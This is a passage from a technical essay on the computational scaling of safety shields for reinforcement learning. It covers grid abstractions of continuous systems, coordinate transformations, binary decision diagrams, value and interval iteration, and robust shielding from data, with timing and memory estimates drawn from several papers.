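The paper's reinforcement learning experiment was much simpler. An agent controlled the cars following a lead car and had to keep neighbouring cars more than 5 metres and at most 200 metres apart. With up to ten cars, the shielded agents never crashed, while the unshielded agent for ten cars crashed in 983 simulations. Each shield was local and did not guarantee recovery, so the experiment tested neither a large specification nor a large joint model. The paper gives no synthesis times.

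### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

*Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* studies requirements that need a memory of past positions. With one time step as the unit of time, a vehicle's speed and acceleration at step t are

s_t − s_(t−1) and s_t − 2s_(t−1) + s_(t−2),

where s_t is its position. Jerk, the change in acceleration, depends on four positions. In general, a limit on the k-th derivative depends on k + 1 consecutive positions.

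A straightforward shield stores all k + 1 positions in the sequence. The paper's direct method stores only k, because the next position completes the sequence. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner prove that some requirements need this much memory. In their example, the environment reveals one bit, the agent passes through k − 1 identical cells, and the agent must then repeat the bit. A shield that stores fewer than k positions no longer has the bit when the agent has to choose.

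With S positions and A actions, the direct method takes time proportional to S^(k+1) · A in the worst case. If at most B positions are reachable from any position in one step, and at most B positions lead to it, the program can skip impossible histories and reduce this to

S · B^k · A.

The experiments used a 41×41 grid with 25 actions and limits on three derivatives. Each move could reach at most 36 positions, which reduces the worst case from about 2 × 10^14 operations to about 2 billion.

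A third method adds the limits one at a time. It first finds the histories from which the vehicle can obey the speed limit, then checks only those against the acceleration limit, and continues this way through the remaining limits. The table shows some results from a laptop, with a 60-second timeout.

| Positions | Largest commanded move | Derivatives limited | Storing k + 1 positions | Direct method | One limit at a time |
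|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,681 | 4 × 4 | 3 | 39.7 s | 1.92 s | 1.37 s |
| 441 | 4 × 2 | 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.54 s |
| 2,541 | 6 × 2 | 5 | 27.2 s | 3.29 s | 1.34 s |
| 56,991 | 12 × 6 | 4 | Over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s |
| 65,461 | 12 × 6 | 4 | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | 24.3 s |
| 65,461 | 16 × 6 | 4 | Over 60 s | Over 60 s | Over 60 s |

Much of the growth comes from storing past positions. The direct method took four times as long on the 441-position grid as on the 1,681-position grid, because the smaller grid had limits on five derivatives instead of three. Storing one fewer position reduced the time for the 1,681-position grid from 39.7 to 1.92 seconds and the memory from 2,420 to 220 megabytes.

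The last two rows have the same number of positions, but more histories are possible in the final row because the vehicle can move farther in one step and the limits on speed and acceleration are looser. With the tighter limits, the program discarded about 90 percent of the histories before checking the higher derivatives, but with the looser limits it discarded none and ran out of time. A stricter requirement can therefore make synthesis easier if the program applies it early enough.

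These time-outs do not mark a firm limit on size. The fifth grid has 15 percent more positions than the fourth, so if time grew in proportion, the direct method would have needed about 55 seconds. It may have only just missed the deadline.

The memory could also be part of the environment abstraction. If the model's states already include position and speed, enforcing a speed limit requires no additional memory. The game would be about as large, but its size would come from the abstraction instead of the specification. For requirements about motion, the division between the two is therefore partly a modelling choice.

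### How rich are the specifications in reinforcement learning?

In the reinforcement learning case studies described so far, the specification rarely multiplies the number of states by much. The factor is 1 for Pac-Man, the bouncing ball and the robots that only have to avoid collisions. It is 3 for the grid with bombs and 6 for the water tank. The largest factor is 24, for the network game. By comparison, adding one robot to a 9×9 grid multiplies the number of positions by 81.

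When the abstraction takes a lot of computation to build, multiplying the number of states by a moderate factor increases the total computation by less than that factor. If the bouncing ball needed a six-state timer, its game would grow from 1,430,000 states to 8,580,000, but the tool would not have to repeat its simulations for each timer state, because the timer does not affect how the ball moves.

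The specification is therefore unlikely to have stopped any of these studies from using larger models. The studies provide little evidence about richer requirements because hardly any of them tried any. The hardware experiments suggest that such requirements may also be uncommon in practice. Bloem and colleagues expected their slowest cases to matter little because a system's critical rules are usually few and often need no memory.

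The limit could matter more if a robot had to obey many rules with separate deadlines, or if its rules changed during operation. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that current shields enforce an objective fixed at design time, although safety requirements often vary. If ten rules could each be switched on or off, there would be 2^10 = 1,024 specifications. Engineers could compute a shield for each one in advance, or include the ten switches in a single game and multiply its size by up to 1,024.

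## How fine a grid does a continuous system need?

For a system with continuous quantities such as position, speed or voltage, the number of states depends on how finely engineers divide each quantity. They choose a range R and a cell width w for every dimension, and with d dimensions the number of cells is

(R₁ / w₁) × (R₂ / w₂) × … × (R_d / w_d).

The bouncing-ball shield mentioned earlier covers velocities from −13 to 13 metres per second and heights from 0 to 11 metres, both in steps of 0.02. That makes 1,300 × 550 = 715,000 cells. Recording whether the ball has stopped doubles the number to 1,430,000.

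Halving the cell width along every axis multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 64 in six. Adding dimensions has a much larger effect. The table assumes 100 intervals per dimension and simulations from three points per dimension in every cell.

| Dimensions | Cells | Simulations per action | Time at a million simulations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 90,000 | 0.09 s |
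| 4 | 10^8 | 8.1 × 10^9 | 2.25 hours |
| 6 | 10^12 | 7.3 × 10^14 | 23 years |

The position and velocity of a single drone in three-dimensional space already make six dimensions, which is one reason some shields use no grid.

### When the cells are too coarse

Using fewer cells is not always possible, because the winning region can be empty on a coarse grid even when the system is easy to control. The master's thesis *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, 2022) demonstrates this with a game called Random Walk. A player starts at position 0 and must pass position 1 within one unit of time. A slow step covers a distance of 0.10 and takes 0.12 units of time. A fast step covers 0.17 and takes only 0.05, but carries a higher penalty. Each distance and time can vary by up to 0.04 in either direction.

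In each step, a player who always moves fast covers a distance of at least 0.13 and uses at most 0.09 units of time, so the player arrives within eight steps and 0.72 units of time.

On a grid with cells 0.1 wide, the algorithm finds no safe action at the start. After one fast step, the player has covered at least 0.13 and is in the second cell or beyond. The abstraction records only the cell, so the next calculation has to allow for a player at the cell's near edge, 0.10. The guaranteed progress per step therefore shrinks from 0.13 to 0.10, and the time per step grows from 0.09 to 0.10 in the same way. After ten steps, the player may have only just reached position 1 when the time runs out.

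Brorholt computed the shield for four cell widths. The progress and time in the table follow from the rules of the game.

| Cell width | Cells | Guaranteed progress per fast step | Longest time per fast step | Safe action at the start? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.05 | 576 | 0.10 | 0.10 | No |
| 0.02 | 3,600 | 0.12 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.005 | 57,600 | 0.13 | 0.09 | Yes |

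Reducing the cell width from 0.1 to 0.05 quadruples the number of cells but doesn't help at the start, because both widths round the values to the same numbers. At a width of 0.02, nine fast steps are enough, and 0.10 units of time remain. At 0.005 the rounding disappears and the player has more time to spare, so the shield can allow slow steps in more places.

The rounding happens at every step, so a system that takes many small steps needs especially fine cells. If the cells in Random Walk were 0.2 wide, the guaranteed progress would round down to zero, and the player in the model might never leave the first cell.

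### Finding the successors by simulation

In Random Walk, a simple formula gives every cell that an action can reach, but the bouncing ball is harder. A player must keep the ball from ever coming to rest, and decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it downwards, which works only if the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground. The ball loses between 3 and 15 percent of its speed each time it bounces on the ground. Brorholt tried to derive a formula for the cells the ball can reach. For starting cells from which the ball might hit the ground, the mathematics program Maple produced expressions hundreds of lines long but no usable answer.

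The thesis therefore uses the sampling approach that Uppaal Coshy later adopted. A program simulates the ball from regularly spaced points in each cell until the next decision and records where it ends up. Brorholt calls this the "barbaric" method, a term from the computer scientist Oded Maler. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) then applied the method to several hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden changes such as a bounce.

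When outcomes are random, the 2023 method either assumes the worst value, such as the greatest loss of speed in a bounce, or spreads the sample points over the random values as well. Somebody has to work out how to do this for each system. Uppaal Coshy, which Brorholt and colleagues presented in 2025, draws the outcomes at random instead. It can therefore handle almost any model automatically, but it is more likely to miss a rare outcome.

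If the abstraction contains every possible successor, a coarse grid only makes the shield less permissive. But if the simulations miss a successor, an action looks safer than it is.

To measure how often this happens, Brorholt and colleagues sampled 100 million states of the ball and checked whether the abstraction contained the transition that followed. With three points per dimension and cells no wider than 1, it did in more than 99 percent of cases. A run of 120 seconds has 1,200 decisions, so even a 1 percent error rate would mean about a dozen missing transitions per run. Most do no harm, because the missed cell usually lies next to one the simulations found, and both are usually safe. Errors matter mainly near the edge of the winning region.

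They also tested the finished shields over a million runs with an agent that chose its actions at random. A trained agent would have been a weaker test, because it might have avoided danger on its own.

### Results for four systems

Besides the ball, the 2023 experiments include three larger case studies. In cruise control, the two-car version of the platoon described earlier, a car follows another as closely as possible without hitting it, while the front car speeds up and slows down freely. A boost converter has to turn 10 volts into 15 and keep its output within half a volt of that target. An oil pump has to keep the amount of oil in a tank between two limits while a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random deviations.

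The computer had an AMD Ryzen 7 5700X processor and 33 gigabytes of memory. Where the table gives a range of times, the shortest is for two sample points per dimension and the longest is for 16 points (for the ball) or four points (for the other systems).

| System | Cell width | Cells | Synthesis time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 to 11 min | Unsafe with 2 points, no violation found with 4 or more |
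| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | 17 to 57 min | No violation found |
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | 2 min | No safe action at the start |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 13 to 36 min | No violation found |
| Boost converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | 41 s to 3.5 min | Shield with 2 points, no safe action at the start with 3 or 4 |
| Boost converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | 4 to 18 min | No violation found |
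| Boost converter | 0.01 | 7 million | 16 to 79 min | No violation found |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | 3 min | No safe action at the start |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 32 min to 5 h 23 min | No violation found |

Halving the width multiplies the number of cells by about eight for cruise control and about four for the other systems, so the width applies to three dimensions in cruise control and two in the others. The converter and the pump have further variables, such as the converter's output resistance and whether the pump is running, but their number of divisions evidently stayed the same.

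Cruise control and the oil pump both failed on the coarser grid. Brorholt and colleagues tried those grids with only two points per dimension, but more points would not have helped, because extra points can only add successors. Each added successor makes it harder for an action to count as safe.

On the converter's coarsest grid, sampling two points per dimension produced a shield, but sampling three or four revealed more successors, which left no safe action at the start. The two-point shield exists only because the program missed some transitions. It passed the million test runs, so those transitions may matter little in practice. But no method that includes every successor could have produced a shield on that grid.

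For the ball, the missing transitions did matter. With cells 0.02 wide and two points per dimension, the test found an unsafe run. Using four points per dimension took only 24 seconds longer, and the test then found no unsafe runs.

### How much of the time goes into building the model?

Brorholt and colleagues report only total times, but they varied the number of sample points on the same grid, which allows an estimate of each part. With n points per dimension, the total time for the ball on 900,000 cells is very close to

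100 s + 2.2 s × n².

The first term is the time for everything that does not depend on the number of simulations, which is probably mostly solving the game. The second is the time for the simulations, which is about 85 percent of the total with 16 points per dimension and about a quarter with four.

On 3.6 million cells, the times roughly fit 980 s + 9.5 s × n². The simulation time grew about fourfold, in line with the number of cells, but the other part grew almost tenfold. The code in Brorholt's thesis offers a possible explanation. It goes through all the cells in every round until a round changes nothing, so its running time is proportional to the number of cells times the number of rounds. If the 2023 program works the same way, a finer grid makes each round longer and may also require more rounds. The linear-time backward search described at the beginning avoids this repetition.

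For the other systems, simulation takes up more of the time. Going from two to four points per dimension made synthesis take five times as long for the converter on 1.7 million cells and ten times as long for the pump, so the extra simulations account for about 80 percent of the converter's total time and 90 percent of the pump's.

A proof of safety requires a method that cannot miss successors. Brorholt and colleagues compared simulation to one such method, JuliaReach, a program that calculates a region guaranteed to contain every state the system can reach. The computation for the ball's 3.6 million cells took 41 hours with JuliaReach and 19 minutes using simulation with four points per dimension. If solving the game took about 16 minutes in both cases, finding successors took more than 99 percent of the 41 hours.

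JuliaReach also needed more resolution. It divides time into steps. With steps of 0.002, it ran for over 24 hours and found no safe action at the start, but it succeeded with steps of 0.001. With cells 0.02 wide, it could not find a shield, although the sampling method could. The regions it calculates are slightly too large, which makes the grid approximation more conservative. The ball's linear equations of motion also make it a favourable case for such a program.

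### Reducing the number of cells

The easiest way to shrink a grid is to leave out a variable. The ball model also contains a clock that measures the time until the player's next decision, but the clock is always zero when the player chooses, so the grid needs no dimension for it. Uppaal Coshy lets the user omit such variables and sets each to its starting value during the simulations. If an omitted variable affects safety, the shield may be unsafe.

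The tool also allows a different width for each dimension, whereas the 2023 program used one width for all of them. This may be one reason the tool's grid for the boost converter has only 136,800 cells, fewer than half as many as the coarsest grid from 2023.

The grid also has a limited range, but the ball's rules don't limit its height or speed, so some simulations end outside the grid. The user must decide whether to count leaving the grid as safe or unsafe. Counting it as unsafe makes the shield stricter, because the shield then also forbids hitting the ball when it is already moving very fast.

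Changing the coordinates can bring a larger saving. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, explain the idea with a point that circles an obstacle at the centre of a plane. The point keeps the same distance from the centre, so it never hits the obstacle. On a 4×4 grid, however, every square contains some state from which the point moves into a square already marked unsafe, so the backward search ends with all 16 squares unsafe.

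If the state variables are instead the point's angle and its distance from the centre, the distance never changes. The point therefore stays in the same row of cells, and the search removes only the cells that touch the obstacle.

For the bouncing ball, the corresponding quantity is mechanical energy. For a ball with a mass of one kilogram at height p and velocity v, it is

E = 9.81 p + v² / 2.

In free flight the ball's energy stays constant, but a grid of heights and velocities does not preserve it. At 10 metres per second, the states in a cell 0.02 wide differ in energy by up to about 0.4 joules. The opponent in the game can choose the lowest value at each of the ten steps per second, so the ball could appear to lose 4 joules in a second of flight at that speed. With cells 0.1 wide it could appear to lose 20 joules, about half of the 39 it needs to reach a height of 4 metres, so rounding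 alone could bring it to rest.

A grid of energy and velocity avoids most of this loss. The second coordinate is necessary because the player can hit the ball only above 4 metres, and energy alone does not determine the height. When height replaced velocity, the search marked every cell unsafe, because energy and height together do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling.

In the 2024 paper's third case study, a moving cart has to balance a pole. Nobody knew of a suitable conserved quantity, so Brorholt and colleagues looked for a transformation by experiment. On a 20×20 grid of the pole's angle and angular velocity, the full backward search leaves no safe cells, so they stopped it after three rounds, when the approximate shape of the safe region was still visible, and fitted a curve through its middle. Replacing the angular velocity with the distance from this curve straightened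 the region, and a 20×20 grid was then enough.

| System | Cells before | Cells after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite avoiding obstacles | 176,400 | 27,300 | 161 s | 10 s |
| Bouncing ball | 520,000 | 650 | 19 min | 1.3 s |
| Cart and pole | 900 | 400 | 0.51 s | 0.24 s |

These numbers probably overstate the time saved for the ball. The 19 minutes appear to come from the 2023 run on 3.6 million cells. In the same experiments, a grid of 900,000 cells took just over two minutes with four points per dimension, so 520,000 cells should have taken less. On that basis, the transformation made synthesis less than 100 times faster, not almost 900 times as calculated from the table. The Uppaal Coshy runs are a fairer comparison because both used the same tool. Synthesis took 218 seconds on the original grid of 1,430,000 cells and 5 seconds on a transformed grid of 1,300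 cells, so the transformation made it about 44 times faster.

The transformation preserves the guarantee as long as the successor calculation includes every possibility. It also did not make the agents perform worse. In all three systems, an agent with a transformed shield achieved the best results.

Of the two examples with large grids, the satellite gained proportionally less because its obstacles have curved edges in both coordinate systems, and the cells behind them still need to be small. Brorholt and colleagues believe that many practical systems will need transformations of this kind, and they plan to generalize the procedure for the pole. The grids in all three examples have only two dimensions. A better choice of coordinates can reduce the number of intervals per dimension, but the total number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

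### Storing the finished shield

A program merges the cells of a finished Uppaal Coshy shield and turns the shield into a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the velocity below 3?"

The program starts with one cell and extends it into a larger rectangle, one direction at a time. All cells in the rectangle must allow the same actions, and the rectangle must not overlap a finished one or cut another region in two. When the rectangle cannot grow any further, the program starts on the next one. The result allows exactly the same actions as the original shield, though a different order of steps might have produced fewer rectangles.

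| Shield | Cells | Regions after merging | Time for merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 2,972 | 53 s |
| Boost converter | 136,800 | 571 | 21 s |
| Random Walk | 40,000 | 60 | 1.5 s |
| Water tank | 168 | 24 | 0.1 s |

The water tank in this table is a different model from the one with 602 states. The ball's transformed grid needs only 79 regions after merging, so a change of coordinates saves storage as well as synthesis time. In the 2024 experiments, which used a different tree-building method, the satellite's tree also shrank, from 4,913 nodes to 544, and the ball's from 940 to 49.

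Fine cells are useful mainly along the boundaries between regions with different allowed actions. In two dimensions, halving the cell width quadruples the number of cells, but a smooth boundary passes through only about twice as many. The stored shield should therefore grow more slowly than the grid.

### A small grid that moves with a robot

A shield for a robot exploring a large area needs a grid of only the robot's immediate surroundings. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) uses a grid that moves with the robot and has three dimensions, two for the robot's position in the plane and one for its heading. The shield treats everything beyond the visible square as unsafe. Each step reveals more of the map and moves this boundary along with the robot, so the robot always has a safe action at the next step.

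The obstacles inside the square change as the robot moves. On the coarsest grid, the square has 20 × 20 = 400 positions, each free or blocked, so preparing a shield for every combination would require 2^400 shields. Corsi and colleagues instead compute one shield in advance for each position that could be blocked. During the run, their program keeps only the actions allowed by every shield for the obstacles in view.

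Two obstacles can together create a dead end that neither creates alone, so the program then repeats the backward search. This second search is faster than starting again because the program has already removed many of the transitions.

Their abstraction contains every possible successor, including the effects of small disturbances, so the shields come with a proof. The experiments ran on a laptop with an Intel Core Ultra 7 processor and 32 GB of memory. The paper reports the time to build the abstraction separately from the time to solve the games. The cell counts below are estimates that leave out the fence, and the last column divides the solving time by the number of shields.

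| Cell size (position, heading) | Cells | Building the abstraction | Number of shields | Solving all the games | Solving one game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 | 8,400 | 132 s | 400 | 60 s | 0.15 s |
| 0.08, 0.25 | 15,700 | 280 s | 625 | 155 s | 0.25 s |
| 0.06, 0.20 | 34,900 | 575 s | About 1,100 | 565 s | 0.5 s |

At every resolution, building the abstraction took about a thousand times as long as solving the game for a single shield. Total solving time gets closer to building time as the grid becomes finer because a finer grid has more positions, and the program needs a shield for each.

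Building the game is slow because the robot has 85 actions, one for each combination of 5 speeds and 17 turning rates. On the finest grid, the program had to find the successors of about 3 million cell-action pairs. The program stores the game in binary decision diagrams.

In tests on 70 random navigation problems, adapting the shield took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, and was up to five times faster than computing a new one. The speedup was greatest on the finest grid. These times are still long compared with the model's 0.1-second time step. A robot that needs two seconds to update its shield would have to stop and wait, or travel for 20 time steps with an outdated one. In some simulations the robot also got stuck, because the shield kept it safe but did not ensure progress.

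### When the transition probabilities are unknown

All the methods above need a model that can predict the next state. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) estimates the transitions from the agent's experience instead. It assumes a linear MDP, in which every transition probability is a weighted sum of known functions, called features. The method estimates the unknown weights and calculates a cautious estimate of the probability of staying safe. It replaces cells with a lattice of points and gives each state the value of the nearest point.

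To account for the distance between a state and its nearest point, the theory subtracts

d · L · δ

from the estimated probability at each step of the calculation. Here d is the number of features, L is the fastest rate at which any feature can change, and δ is the greatest distance to the nearest point. If the points are too far apart, this correction leaves no state safe, just as cells that are too coarse do.

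The experiment uses a version of MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to climb out. The lattice has 6,000 points (200 positions by 30 velocities), and the method uses 108 features for the three actions. With DQN, a standard learning algorithm, all 30 training runs were completely safe with the shield, compared with 9 of 30 without it, and the number that reached the goal rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, another algorithm, all 30 shielded runs were also safe, but the number that reached the goal fell from 23 to 20, probably because the shield blocked some of the fast movements the car needs.

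This lattice seems much too coarse for the theoretical guarantee. A rough calculation from the published features, scaled as the theory requires, gives a correction of about 10, while a probability can't exceed 1. The experiment presumably used a smaller correction. Reducing the correction from 10 to 0.1 with a finer lattice alone would require points 100 times closer together in both dimensions, or 60 million points for a system with only two variables.

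Hashimoto and colleagues describe the single rate L as a cautious first choice and suggest estimating it separately for different parts of the state space. They also propose placing more points near the edge of the safe region and fewer elsewhere. For now they limit the method to continuous systems with few dimensions, because the lattice grows with the number of dimensions as any other grid does.

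## Is solving the game itself ever the bottleneck?

Backward search solves a fully built game graph in linear time, so memory usually becomes the limit before time does. The main exceptions are games that a program has to solve without building the whole graph.

### How many states fit in memory

The solver runs in linear time because it follows each link from an action to a possible next state at most once. For each state, it counts the actions it has not ruled out. When it finds a lost state, it follows the links backwards to every action that might lead there, rules out those actions and lowers the counts. A state whose count reaches zero is also lost.

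If each state has 5 actions, each action has 5 possible successors, and a 4-byte number identifies each successor, then each state needs 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 bytes. A game with 10^9 states therefore takes up 100 GB. A game with 10^12 states takes up 125 TB, because 4 bytes can number only about 4.3 billion states, so each successor needs 5 bytes. Following transitions backwards also requires a list of each state's predecessors, which roughly doubles these totals.

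At 200 bytes per state, a desktop computer with 16 GB of memory can hold about 80 million states. If it follows 10 million links per second, it solves a game of that size in 200 seconds. A game with a billion states would take about 42 minutes and need 200 GB of memory.

The measurements in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* are consistent with this. If memory had kept growing in proportion to time on its 1,681-position grid, the direct method would have filled 16 GB after about 2.3 minutes and the method that stores the most past positions after about 4.4 minutes, both well past the 60-second limit.

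A program could keep the graph on disk instead. Reading 100 GB at 1 GB per second takes 100 seconds, so a search that reads the whole graph in each of 1,000 rounds would take about 28 hours.

An inefficient program can also make solving look harder than it is. Suppose a one-way corridor of a million cells ends at a trap. Every cell is lost, but the search finds them one at a time. A program that rechecks every cell in every round needs a million rounds and 10^12 checks, while the linear method follows about a million links. At 10 million operations per second, the first takes about 28 hours and the second takes a tenth of a second. The bouncing-ball program may have lost time this way.

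### When a compressed graph helps

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents each state as a string of bits and tests the bits one at a time. When different bit values lead to the same remaining tests, it stores those tests only once.

Suppose two robots share a grid of 1,024 × 1,024 cells. Each position takes 20 bits, so there are 2^40 joint positions, or about 1.1 trillion. A BDD can recognise a collision by comparing the first bit of both positions, then the second, and so on. It only has to track whether all the bits so far were equal, which takes three nodes per pair of bits, so the whole set of collisions fits into 60 nodes.

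The order of the questions matters a great deal. If the BDD asks for all 20 bits of the first robot's position before it asks about the second robot, it has to remember the entire first position. The same set then needs

3 × 2^20 − 3 = 3,145,725

nodes. Solvers can search for a better order, but some sets have no good one.

BDDs compress irregular sets poorly. For a random selection from 2^30 states (about a billion), the BDD has around 67 million nodes, which take about 1.1 GB at 16 bytes per node. A plain list with one bit for each state takes only 134 MB.

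Even if the unsafe states and the final winning region are both simple, the intermediate sets in the search may be irregular. The solver must also represent the transitions, which involve the bits of two successive states and the action. The number of states alone is therefore not enough to predict whether a BDD-based solver will succeed.

No other representation can remove this difficulty in every case. A short list of variables and rules can describe a game with exponentially many states, and deciding who wins a safety game given in this form is EXPTIME-complete, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. This result concerns the worst case, and practical games may be much more regular.

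Corsi and colleagues, whose robot shield uses BDDs, timed building the abstraction and solving the games separately. Building the abstraction took 69 percent of the total time on their coarsest grid, where the program solved 400 games, and about half on the finest, where it solved about 1,100. An explicit solver could also have handled these grids, which had at most about 35,000 cells, so the experiment does not show how far BDDs can extend the method.

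### Calculating risks instead of winning regions

In a model with probabilities, the solver has to find a number for each state instead of a yes or no. Value iteration does this by going through all the states repeatedly. Each pass looks one step further ahead, so a horizon of h steps needs h passes and a total of

states × actions × successors per action × h

small calculations. With 100,000 states, 5 actions, 5 successors and a horizon of 100, that makes 250 million, which takes 2.5 seconds at 100 million calculations per second.

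The number of passes is harder to predict when there is no horizon. The lowest achievable risk β(s) then satisfies

β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · β(s′),

with β(s) = 1 in unsafe states. Value iteration usually starts with a risk of 0 everywhere else and applies this equation until the numbers almost stop changing. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out that this gives only a lower bound and that the result may be poor if the program stops too early.

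Stopping an iterative solver when its estimate barely changes can greatly underestimate the risk. For example, a machine might fail with probability 0.0001 in each step, finish its job with the same probability, and otherwise continue. Failing and finishing are equally likely, so the true risk of failure is 0.5. The first pass raises the estimate from 0 to only 0.0001. A solver that stops when the change is below 0.001 would return that estimate, which is 5,000 times too low.

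Interval iteration, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used in their experiments, also calculates an upper bound, starting from 1. The true risk lies between the two bounds. In the example, each pass shrinks the gap by only 0.02 percent, so reducing it to 0.001 takes about 34,500 passes. If a model with 100,000 states behaved like this throughout, solving it would take about 14 minutes per bound at the speed assumed above. The model would fit into about 30 MB, even with 8 bytes for each probability, so solving can be slow in a model far too small to cause memory problems.

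The upper bound can also get stuck above the true risk. If a robot can circle safely forever, the estimate for each state on its route depends on the estimate for the next, so an estimate of 1 for every state satisfies the equation even though the true risk is 0. A general solver has to find such loops and treat them separately. The environments in the 2025 experiments had only trivial loops.

### Value iteration and linear programming

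Linear programming, which maximizes or minimizes a sum subject to linear inequalities, can find the same risks without repeated passes. One version looks for the largest values x(s) that satisfy

x(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′)

for every state s and action a, with x fixed at 1 in unsafe states and at 0 wherever the agent can avoid all risk. A model with 100,000 states and 5 actions gives up to 100,000 unknowns and 500,000 inequalities.

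Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that linear programming takes polynomial time in theory but is inefficient in practice. Many methods for solving linear programs repeatedly solve large systems of equations. If the solver does not exploit the many zeros in such a system, doubling the number of states multiplies the work of each step by eight, whereas a pass of value iteration only takes twice as long. But linear programming avoids the tens of thousands of passes that value iteration needs when risk builds up slowly. The 2025 paper does not compare the two methods' running times.

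Its models range from 81 states to just over 100,000. The largest represents a 15 × 19 Pac-Man maze with one ghost and leaves out the coins. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues present it as evidence that the method can handle large state spaces. They give no synthesis times, but by the estimate above, 16 GB of memory would hold a model more than 500 times as large.

Adding a risk budget to each state would make the number of states infinite, because the budget can take any value between 0 and 1. The solver avoids this by calculating β only for the original states. The learning agent must handle the budget instead, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues warn that the larger state and action spaces may slow its learning.

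Heck and colleagues report that the risk calculation finished in under a second for each of their four models, which had 15, 797, 1,859 and about 87,000 states. Every run used one processor core and at most 16 GB of memory.

### Tempest and its successor

Tempest, a shield-synthesis tool from 2021, extends Storm, the program that Jansen and colleagues used to calculate risks for their Pac-Man shield. Pranger and Könighofer know of no other shield-synthesis tool for probabilistic environments, so Tempest's limits affect much of this research. Tempest originally produced a table of risks that users had to read into their own learning programs. Its 2026 successor, TempestPy, automates this step in Python.

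Tempest could already solve games that combine probabilities with an opponent, but without a guarantee that its numerical errors were on the safe side. The new version extends the guarantee to these games through new algorithms, which TempestPy uses by default.

This makes the result more reliable but doesn't allow a larger model to fit in memory. TempestPy still stores every state explicitly, and Pranger and Könighofer report no model sizes or solving times. A table of risks for 10^9 states with 5 actions each would take 40 GB at 8 bytes per entry, in addition to the model itself.

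A symbolic version, which they plan to add, would need a variant of the BDD whose endpoints are numbers instead of yes or no, with a separate endpoint for each distinct number. If a million cells of a slippery grid all have different risks, the diagram has at least a million endpoints and is larger than a plain list. Symbolic methods may therefore help more with worst-case games than with risk calculations, unless many states share the same risk.

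### When the probabilities come from data

Several recent shielding methods estimate transition probabilities from data and allow for errors in the estimates. A robust Markov decision process gives each action a set of possible transition probabilities instead of exact ones. In the most common version, each probability lies in an interval, and the solver assumes the worst values the intervals permit.

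Finding these values takes little extra work. Suppose an action can lead to three states with risks of 0.5, 0.1 and 0, and their probabilities lie between 0.1 and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and 0.3 and 0.6. The solver first gives each state its minimum probability, which leaves 0.4 to distribute. It adds as much as possible to the most dangerous state, then to the next. The worst case is 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the risk is

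0.3 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.19.

The only extra work in robust value iteration is sorting the successors by risk, so it should scale with the number of states much as ordinary value iteration does.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) applies robust shielding to models with 225 to 4,950 states. The largest combines a 225-cell grid with a 22-state specification automaton for the rule that an agent that touches a bomb must reach a medic within 10 steps and stay there for one more. The Pac-Man model has 4,624 states and leaves out the coins. Each of its 28 free cells can hold a coin, so the full game has up to 2^28 times as many states, or about 1.2 trillion.

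The paper gives no solving times, but collecting the data probably took more computation than solving the game. The experiments used up to 20,000 samples for every action in every state. If Pac-Man has five actions, that is up to 462 million samples. One pass of value iteration over the same model, with five successors per action, needs about 116,000 calculations, so 4,000 passes would take about as many calculations as there were samples. With too few samples, the sets of possible probabilities were so large that no shield could meet the safety requirement in the slippery version of Pac-Man.

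*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), describes a shield built from a fixed dataset. To make all the intervals contain the true probabilities with an overall confidence of 1 − δ, their method sets the margin of error for an action with N samples to

η = √( ln(2T/δ) / (2N) ),

where T is the number of transitions in the model. For a margin of 0.01 and 90 percent confidence, a model with 1,000 transitions needs about 49,500 samples per action in each state. A model with a million transitions needs about 84,000. It also has a thousand times as many state-action pairs if the number of successors stays the same, so the total amount of data grows about 1,700-fold.

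Galesloot and colleagues used four test environments. Three have between 26 and 64 states. The fourth, a 7 × 7 Pac-Man maze with two ghosts, has about 118,000, which matches the 49³ = 117,649 combinations of positions. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times, and each dataset required a new model and a new solution. They report no times, but a single solution was probably quick, given the number of repetitions.

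Adding ghosts would soon change that. The next table assumes that Pac-Man has four actions, each ghost can move in four directions, and all of them move at once. Each transition takes 20 bytes to store the successor and the two ends of the interval.

| Ghosts | States | Transitions | Memory | One pass at 100 million transitions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 117,649 | 7.5 million | 150 MB | 0.08 s |
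| 3 | 5.8 million | 1.5 billion | 30 GB | 15 s |
| 4 | 282 million | 289 billion | 5.8 TB | 48 min |

The computer in the study had 128 GB of memory. By this estimate, it could hold the three-ghost model but only about 2 percent of the four-ghost model. With three ghosts, 100 passes would take about 25 minutes, so memory would still be the first obstacle to adding a fourth.

### Solving the model again during training

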